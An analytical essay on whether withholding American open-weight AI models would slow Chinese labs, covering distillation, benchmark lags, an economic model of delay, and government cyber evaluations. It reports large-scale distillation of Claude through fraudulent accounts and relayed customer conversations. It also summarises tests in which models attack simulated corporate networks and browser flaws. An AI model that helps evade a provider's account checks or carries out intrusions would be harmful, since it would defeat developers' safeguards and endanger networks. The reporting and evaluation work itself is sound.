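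Anyone with the weights can read the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. A hosted service usually returns only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. It may also hide the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, which is valuable training material. American labs at first withheld this reasoning partly because rivals could distill from it, according to Interconnected's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss*. gpt-oss shows its reasoning in full. A hosted provider can also close the account of a customer it notices making millions of suspicious requests, but it can't monitor or stop a model running in someone else's data center. Officials accuse Chinese labs of distilling hosted American models anyway, so the labs may be able to get some of the text without open weights.

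Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* compared further reinforcement learning with distillation, starting from the same 8-billion-weight model. In distillation, this student model wrote answers and learned to match a larger teacher model's full probabilities at each token. Distillation gave clearly better results on mathematics and code with about a tenth of the computing time. The teacher was another Qwen model, which suited the method because both models split text into the same tokens. An American teacher usually splits text differently, so its probabilities don't line up with a Chinese student's.

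Alibaba ran into this problem in the clearest documented Chinese use of gpt-oss. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu et al., January 2026) describes using the larger gpt-oss model to teach a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The two models had different vocabularies, so the researchers trained the student on the teacher's written answers. For each sampled answer y, they minimized −ln S(y), which makes the student more likely to produce that answer.

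Yan and colleagues still used the probabilities, favoring answers in which the teacher, gpt-oss, was confident and the student was not, since those taught the student most. Later they had the student begin an answer, cut it off at a random point and let gpt-oss finish it, so that the student learned to recover from its own mistakes. After training on 448,000 examples, the student scored 83.3 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 65.6 for Alibaba's original Qwen3 model of the same size. Part of the gain probably came from starting with a newer version of that model.

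So American weights helped a Chinese company make a good small model, but it was designed for modest hardware and was far from the frontier. The method also works with any strong open teacher. Distillation is less useful to a lab trying to build the best model, because the student mostly learns what the teacher can already do.

### What the download leaves out

None of these routes gives a lab what it needs to make the next model. The developer keeps the training data, and much of the newest data is expensive to commission. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic spends on the order of a billion dollars on data, and that China's emerging data industry is far behind that level.

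The weights also do not include the environments for reinforcement learning, which are collections of tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with tests. Even a small collection can matter a great deal if it is good. Alibaba used 3,995 problems in one stage of training its largest Qwen3 model, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps. Someone who downloads Qwen3 gets a model trained on those problems but does not get the problems, and so cannot use them to train a different model.

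Engineering practice is harder to define. DeepSeek tried its reasoning method on a model with 30 billion weights before using it on one with 660 billion. It also learned that a setting that limits how much each training step can change the model hurt performance when it was too low and could make training unstable when it was too high. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these details, but much knowledge of this kind never leaves the company that acquired it.

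Downloading American weights does not give a Chinese lab more chips. R1's reinforcement learning ran on 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors. Researchers at Moonshot were shocked when Lambert suggested to them that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand processors' worth of computing. A lab that relies on released weights to make up for a shortage of chips has to wait for the next release before it can improve.

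### Borrowing in both directions

In 2023 most of the borrowing was by Chinese developers from American models, but this is no longer true. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tracked open models through software repositories, research papers and patents. They found that Chinese developers had used American open models extensively and that American developers had adopted Qwen and DeepSeek. Researchers in the two countries engaged with Chinese models at about the same rate.

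American patents are an exception, because they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies are reluctant to disclose their use of Chinese models, since researchers at American companies do cite them in papers. That is plausible but hard to verify, because the difference could also arise from patents taking longer to appear than papers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that American businesses are warming to Chinese models.

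Americans have borrowed methods as well as weights. After DeepSeek showed that a small model could learn to reason from a large model's worked solutions, many groups copied the method. Yan and colleagues list more than a dozen such projects, including two from Nvidia. DeepSeek had also published how R1 worked, so American labs could read that. Chinese frontier labs have mostly been open about the details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

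Some American developers now train their models on the output of Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, which pretrained its model Inkling independently but also used synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Sequoia also cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it is hardly neutral, but Meinhardt and colleagues report a similar trend. They found that 63 percent of new adaptations on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

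### An idea that traveled without weights

Kimi K3 depends partly on an idea from academic papers. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size memory, a matrix W that the model updates as it reads. Each token supplies a key, which acts as an address, and a value to store there.

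Simply adding each new value would soon clutter the memory. The "delta rule" avoids this by first looking up what W already returns for the key k and then storing only the difference from the new value v:

new W = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

where β sets the strength of the correction. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought this rule to transformers in 2021. Songlin Yang and colleagues worked out in 2024 how to run it in parallel along a text, which made it practical on modern chips. Both papers are in the references of *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026), a later work in the same line.

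In late 2024 Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh added forgetting with Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 before each update so that old material fades. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each dimension of the key its own rate of fading. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this lets the model keep some kinds of information while clearing out others, and that the method becomes Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal.

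Moonshot introduced its version in an October 2025 paper, *Kimi Linear*. Yang is one of its authors, according to the full list in *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026), so the idea reached Moonshot through a person as well as through published work. Moonshot used the method in K3 nine months later. It says that K3 turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, and credits Kimi Delta Attention and several other changes in design, training and data. It gives no figure for the attention method alone.

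None of this depended on an American company releasing a model, so a limit on releases would not have prevented it. American developers drew on the same research. Ai2 used Gated DeltaNet in its open model Olmo Hybrid, and Nvidia's recent Nemotron models have a related design, according to Interconnects. In May 2026, Hatamizadeh and Kautz published a successor with Yejin Choi, *Gated DeltaNet-2*, which cites Moonshot's paper.

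## How far apart are American and Chinese models?

In early December 2026, the best American AI model was about three months ahead of the best Chinese one, but among open-weight models the best Chinese model led by about three months. Raschka (2026) calculated both figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models released years apart.

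On December 3 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Moonshot's K3, had 337 and led the open-weight models. Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. These scores give three gaps:

| Gap on December 3, 2026 | Ahead | Behind | Points | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best American and best Chinese model | Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 31 | 93 |
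| Best closed and best open model | Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 31 | 93 |
| Best Chinese open and best American open model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | 14 | 84 |

In the table, the American lead over China equals the closed lead over open models because Moonshot publishes its best model and Anthropic does not. (This assumes that no closed Chinese model scores higher than K3.1 Pro.) The two leads can differ when a Chinese company offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Moonshot began hosting K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points on a separate scale, the Intelligence Index, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The best models with published weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 32. The American lead over China was therefore 12 points, and the closed lead over open models was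 26.

How much a Chinese developer could learn from an American release depends mostly on the gap between the two countries' open models. A Chinese lab can download Ergo, but it can also download K3.1 Pro, which is stronger overall. Ergo may still be useful because it is smaller or better at a particular task. But to give Chinese labs a more capable model than they already have, an American company would have to publish one better than K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.2's 93-day lead roughly measures how much Anthropic would give away by publishing its best model.

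### How to measure a lag

Raschka takes the day a developer published a model's weights and looks back to the first day when a publicly available closed model had at least the same score. In symbols, for an open model with score s on date t:

lag = t − (first date on which the best closed score was at least s)

K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and Moonshot published its weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 launched. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measured to K3.1 Pro's hosted launch on October 23, the lag is 52 days. The 52-day figure is better for comparing what the two countries can build, and the 64-day figure better shows how long people waited to download a model that matched Fable 5.1.

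A lag in months is a poor guide to the difference in ability. Ergo was 84 days and 14 points behind K3.1 Pro, while K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind Fable 5.2. Closed models probably improved faster in the autumn than over the summer, so a similar number of days covered more progress.

On an index from the research institute Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

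Another approach uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies it to data from METR, a research group that tracks this, and arrives at a lag of 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months in Mozilla's fit, so a lead of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

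2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

times as long. Mozilla, which favors open models, also has open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.

Such extrapolations can go badly wrong. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a straight line through past lags on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. On that date, the best open model was 93 days behind on the company's Progress Index. Dborin, who works at the AI company Doubleword, had not taken the forecast seriously himself. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout.

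### The gap in hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The open models in the new tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese, and the closed models they matched were American.

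The two ends of the range come from different tests. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of them require only a technical background, and eight normally require someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

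The seven-month figure comes from tests in which a model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones," uses a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

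UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders, and a model that gets stuck may be bad at long projects rather than at hacking. The researchers did not adjust their setup to get the best performance from the open models, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly.

The comparison also leaves out the latest American progress. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The four-month figure measures how quickly a Chinese lab matched February's level, and UK AISI warns that it is not a prediction of how soon open models will match the April jump.

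Kimi K3 gave an early indication. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hosted model before Moonshot published its weights:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |
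| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | no figure | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Full control of the target program, 41 browser flaws | no figure | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model only a month older, but far behind the American models. The last row comes from ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The agencies tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers get less help with hacking from these models than the scores suggest.

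### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

On general tests K3 came much closer. At its hosted launch, it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in tests by Arena, a company that evaluates models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 also ranked third on the Intelligence Index with 57 points. By September 1 the best open model was two points behind Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price, according to Mozilla. K3 is also far larger than its Chinese open-weight rivals, with 2.8 trillion weights against 753 billion for GLM-5.2 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

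The Axios headline was exaggerated, though. K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when Moonshot published the weights on July 27, so it had matched a closed model from late April but not Fable 5, which came out in June.

K3.1 Pro followed three months later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the three-trillion-weight class and says it can take in a million tokens at once. On the day of the hosted launch, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it had scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. So K3.1 Pro seemed to be ahead of every American model but one.

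Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro dropped to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. K3.1 Pro went from two points ahead of Astra to eleven behind, though neither model had changed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December.

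### Why the estimates disagree

Benchmark tuning is probably one reason for the drop. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on a test's published questions, or on many similar ones, without making it much better at other work. Private questions make this harder, and 60 percent of the new index comes from tests with private questions or answers. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models' lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

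Tests that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show a similar pattern in programming. K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a public test, and Opus 5.5 solved 71.3 percent. On private tasks from Amazon's businesses, K3.1 Pro solved 58.6 percent and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent.

CAISI, the American testing center, found the same with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it did well on a public programming test, scoring 75.3 percent to GPT-5.5's 81.0. But on a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even Opus 4.6. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may be smaller on the public test partly because that test is easier,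 since strong models score close together on an easy test whether or not they were tuned for it.

Tuning can't explain everything, because the gap also depends on the subject. K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in the revised index. It did much worse on the test of scientific research tasks, which Amazon classifies as public, scoring 34 percent to GPT-6 Astra's 63 percent. The revised index gives science a quarter of its weight, so K3.1 Pro's score would probably have fallen even if every question had been public.

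CAISI combines many tests on one scale to reduce the influence of any single test. A model that is 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91 percent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index to calculate a lag of only 2.2 months for the same model.

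| Lag at release, in months | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | more than 7 | just under 7 |
| Combined scale (CAISI; V4 Pro via Digital Watch) | about 8 | about 6 |

The estimated lag depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 depends on who measured it. With estimates of both two and eight months available, people can find support for claiming either that China has caught up or that America has a comfortable lead. The private tests deserve more weight, so the true lag on demanding work is probably longer than the 93 days in Raschka's comparison.

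Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before launching it, the American lead over K3.1 Pro would be about five months instead of three. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the three-month estimate could be too low or too high. Unreleased models don't affect the gap between open models, because only models that people outside the lab can download count as open.

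### The strongest American open models

Amazon tested Ergo alongside most of the other leading open models and published the results on December 1, 2026. The table shows the main American open models, with two Chinese and two closed models for comparison. AutomationBench and Briefcase cover professional work, and their scores come from independent leaderboards. Amazon ran nearly all the other tests itself.

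| Model | Developer | AutomationBench | Briefcase rating | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed, American* | | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 76.4 | 1783 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69.5 | 1797 | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| *Open, Chinese* | | | | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 73.3 | 1672 | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
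| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 62.2 | 1498 | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| *Open, American* | | | | | | |
| Ergo | Amazon | 70.0 | 1615 | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 45.6 | 1527 | 67.3 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 49.7 | 1281 | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 3.0 | 879 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

Amazon left out OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was sixteen months old by then. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was far behind everything else in the table.

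Until Ergo appeared, American open models were much further behind Chinese ones. In early November the leading American candidate was Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion weights. Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points on the revised Intelligence Index, 18 more than the previous small Inkling, and expected it to become the best open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines published the weights (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). K3.1 Pro scored 46 on nearly the same version of the index.

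Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, is less than half the size of K3 and comes close to K3.1 Pro on most of these tests. It is far behind in science but ahead on Amazon's private coding tasks and slightly ahead on FrontierSWE, a public test of software engineering, with 31.5 against 29.3. A Chinese developer might therefore learn something from how Ergo handles software projects. However, the private tasks come from Amazon, which also built Ergo, and even if Amazon kept them out of training, its engineers knew what kind of work they wanted the model to do. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came fourth among open models in an outside ranking for multistep tasks, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small.

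American open models used to be closer to the frontier. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed model when Meta released it in 2024. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

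## Would withholding American weights slow Chinese developers?

Withholding American weights slows a Chinese developer only if the developer has no other quick way to get a comparable model. In late 2026, Chinese developers have an alternative to most American open-weight models, because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is stronger overall than any of them. Keeping a typical American release private would therefore probably delay Chinese labs by a few weeks at most. Withholding a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 could delay them by several months, but no American company publishes the weights of a model that strong.

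Just Security also doubts that limits would slow China, but its main evidence is how often people download Chinese models, which does not show how fast Chinese labs would advance without American weights. That depends on what the labs would do instead.

### Other routes to a comparable model

A Chinese lab that cannot download an American model has at least six substitutes:

- It can train its own model. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Moonshot built K3 by scaling up what every leading lab works on, such as data, algorithms and training environments. He adds that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach.
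- It can download another Chinese lab's model. Moonshot's K2.5 and K2.6 each led the open models on the Intelligence Index in turn, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. GLM-5.2 then took the lead in June 2026. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights and promised to publish them.
- It can distill a hosted American model, either as a paying customer or through accounts that hide who is asking.
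- It can steal the weights. A thief gets the whole model, including one that its developer never meant to publish.
- It can hire or work with people who know the methods, as Moonshot did with Songlin Yang on the attention method in K3.
- It can read published research.

Hiring and reading help a lab train its own model faster, though they don't give it a finished one. In November 2025, Lambert wrote that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some had started work on large models only after DeepSeek's success. However, the open models they were catching up with were themselves behind the best closed models.

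### Commey's model of delay

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to study substitutes in the context of security, not competition. A lab has an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, and a planner who cares about society as a whole decides how to release it. If the lab withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign state, look for substitutes. Defenders, such as the many people who maintain open-source software, do too, but they often have fewer ways to get them. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

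Commey assumes that the time each group needs to find a substitute follows an exponential distribution, so a group still without one has the same chance of finding it in the next week however long it has already waited. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Commey starts with λ = 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

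Someone with several independent routes needs only one of them to succeed, so the rates add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

A lab with two routes that would each take a year on average therefore waits six months on average.

Proposition 1 concerns who comes out ahead when a lab withholds a model. Commey adds up the years in which each group has the capability, and discounts later years at a rate ρ, because access now matters more than access later. If the lab publishes, everyone gets 1/ρ discounted years. If it withholds, a group with rate λ can expect

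A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Commey sets the discount rate ρ at 0.35, so publication gives everyone 2.86 discounted years of access. Withholding leaves adversaries with 2.09 and defenders with 1.90. Both groups lose access, but defenders lose more because they are slower to find substitutes. In general, withholding gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. That advantage alone doesn't justify publishing, since withholding still leaves adversaries with less access than publishing would.

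Proposition 3 gives the point at which publishing becomes better than keeping control. Let D(λ) be the advantage of broad release over control when adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and let H be the harm per year that they do once they have the capability. In the simplest version of the model,

D(λ) = D(0) + (H/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

D(0) describes an adversary that could never find a substitute, which is the worst case for release. As λ rises, the adversary would soon have the capability anyway, so release is to blame for less of the harm and D goes up. If D is negative at first and positive for very fast adversaries, it crosses zero once, at

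λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −ρD(0)/H

Here θ is the worst-case net loss from release, as a share of all the harm the adversary could do with the model. If θ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.35, λ* is 0.35 × 0.75/0.25 = 1.05 per year, an average wait of about 11 months. Release is then better than control unless the adversary would need longer than that.

Sometimes no such threshold exists. If publishing the weights would bring in enough opportunistic attackers, restricting them is better however quickly the foreign state finds a substitute. Release is better, even when that state has almost no alternative, if the benefits of open access are large enough.

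Commey also considers a rival that already has an adequate substitute. The advantage of releasing the model with safeguards is then

(b + d − m)/ρ − I

where b is the extra everyday benefit per year, d is the harm that defenders prevent with the model, m is the extra opportunistic misuse, and I is a one-time cost for weights that nobody can recall. The rival's gain has dropped out completely, because it has the same capability either way. Withholding can still be right, but only to prevent misuse by others or some lasting loss.

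Finally, Commey compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which a wide gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it did best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep to hosted or restricted access | 18.3% |
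| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose illustrative input values instead of estimating them from data. Restricted access won 7.7 percent of the time with narrower input ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones.

Faster adversaries weakened the case for restricted access, which won 25.3 percent of combinations in the slowest quarter of the range and 12.9 percent in the fastest. But opportunistic misuse mattered more. Restricted access won 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. So even in a model built around delay, the case for withholding weights depends largely on misuse, which has little to do with Chinese developers.

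### How much delay would withholding add?

This section extends the model to competition, which Commey does not do. A Chinese lab replaces the adversary, and the United States loses part of its lead. The rule that rates add still applies.

Suppose the lab's routes have a total rate of R per year, and a limit on American releases removes a route with rate r. The average wait rises from 1/R to 1/(R − r), which is an increase of

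1/(R − r) − 1/R = r / (R(R − r))

Nobody has measured these rates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the rates per year are 1.0 for the lab's own training, 1.0 for Chinese open models, 0.5 for distillation of hosted American models, and 0.5 for American open weights. The total is 3.0, so the lab waits four months on average for a given capability. Withholding American weights lowers the total to 2.5 and raises the average wait to 4.8 months, adding a little over three weeks.

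The same American route matters more when the lab has fewer others:

| Routes besides American weights | Wait with American weights | Wait without them | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training, Chinese open models, distillation | 4.0 months | 4.8 months | 0.8 months |
| Own training, Chinese open models | 4.8 months | 6.0 months | 1.2 months |
| Own training, distillation | 6.0 months | 8.0 months | 2.0 months |
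| Own training only | 8.0 months | 12.0 months | 4.0 months |

If no Chinese open models existed, withholding American weights would add two months instead of 0.8. If distillation were also impossible, it would add four. The rate for American weights is 0.5 in every row, so the whole difference comes from the other routes. A limit on releases would therefore work better alongside effective chip controls and safeguards against distillation than alone.

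If every new capability reached Chinese labs 0.8 months later than it otherwise would, they would stay 0.8 months further behind, and the delay would not grow from year to year.

Some American companies might lose more time than the Chinese labs. A startup that builds products on open weights may be unable to afford its own training and unwilling to break Anthropic's terms by distilling Claude. It can still download K3.1 Pro, but it has fewer alternatives than Moonshot does. By Proposition 1, withholding American weights would then delay the startup more than it would delay Moonshot.

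The calculation leaves out some important features of real labs. A training run has a schedule, so a lab that expects to finish its own model in three weeks can lose at most three weeks. The routes also depend on each other, because Chinese open models come from other Chinese labs' training runs and a chip shortage slows all those labs at once. If a shortage cut the first two rates in the example from 1.0 to 0.5 each, withholding American weights would add two months.

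A rate of 0.5 also describes a lab waiting for some American company to publish something suitable. If a company has the weights ready and would post them tomorrow, publication would cut the wait to almost nothing. Blocking that release therefore delays the lab by its whole expected wait by the other routes, which is 4.8 months in the first row. If the lab already has an equivalent model, blocking the release doesn't delay it.

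### A release ahead of China's best model, and one behind it

The best candidate for withholding is a model that is ahead of everything Chinese labs have, such as Fable 5.2, which leads by about three months. If Anthropic published the weights, a Chinese lab could match Fable 5.2 as soon as it had the model running, and could then train it further.

If Anthropic published Fable 5.2's weights under a permissive license, a Chinese lab could also distill the model openly. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts distillation from an open model with such a license as authorized. The lab would not have to get around Anthropic's account checks or risk American sanctions, as it would if it distilled the hosted version.

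One of Commey's examples resembles this situation. An adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5. After a year without a release, the adversary has an 82 percent chance of still lacking the capability, compared with 22 percent for the defenders. Publication therefore adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary's expected capability as to the defenders'. American companies would also gain relatively little from the weights of Fable 5.2, because they can already use it as a hosted service. But Chinese labs are much quicker than the adversary in the example, who takes five years on average to find a substitute.

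Lambert, who generally defends open models, accepts part of this case. He thinks open models should stay somewhat behind closed ones, and that publishing the weights of a model that no other model matched, such as Mythos when Anthropic announced it, would carry serious risks. But he is worried about unknown capabilities rather than Chinese competition, and he thinks publishing Mythos in July would have done relatively little harm.

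Even a frontier release would help some Chinese developers much more than others. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running K3 on a system with at least 64 AI processors. Moonshot and Alibaba have such systems, but a small Chinese company might have to wait for a compressed version or rent the model.

Withholding an American model's weights can do little to slow Chinese labs when the model is already behind. If the government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo's weights, Chinese labs would still have had K3.1 Pro, so the ban would not have delayed any of them in general ability. Everyone who wanted Ergo for other purposes would have lost it. Commey describes this situation for a rival that already has a substitute.

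Models have to be compared task by task, though. Commey points out that one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a complete intrusion. Ergo is smaller than K3.1 Pro and did better on Amazon's private coding tasks. Without Ergo, a Chinese company that wanted a cheap coding model might have had to wait until a Chinese lab published something as good. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3, so that wait might have been short.

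### How far distillation explains Chinese progress

If Chinese labs have made most of their progress by copying hosted American models, they are weaker at training their own than they appear, and they would badly need American weights once American companies closed off the hosted models. Losing the weights as well would matter much less if most of their progress came from their own work.

The American government has taken the first view. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable and said it had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, Uren reports. Scott Bessent had already said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk.

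China rejected the US claim that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology, and said China's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that the US government had shown no evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked in response that Moonshot must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn printed his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, but the government's order kept it offline for most of the rest of June, so Xia's count is not far off.

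Fifteen days is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so K3 as a whole cannot be a copy of Fable. It may be long enough for the last stage of training, where distillation is most useful. DeepSeek used the equivalent of about twelve days on 512 processors to turn its base model into R1. Moonshot could also have collected answers from older Claude models over a much longer period.

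Anthropic has published far more detail than the government. It accused Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* covers a later accusation against Alibaba. Anthropic made further claims in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and a wire story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd summarizes them. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives the September figure for Moonshot.

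| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | before February 2026 | over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | Lawfare |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 93.5 The Lloyd |
| Moonshot | reported in September 2026 | over 23 million | Constantin |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added. In the first, the operators used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek instead passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its responses as training data.

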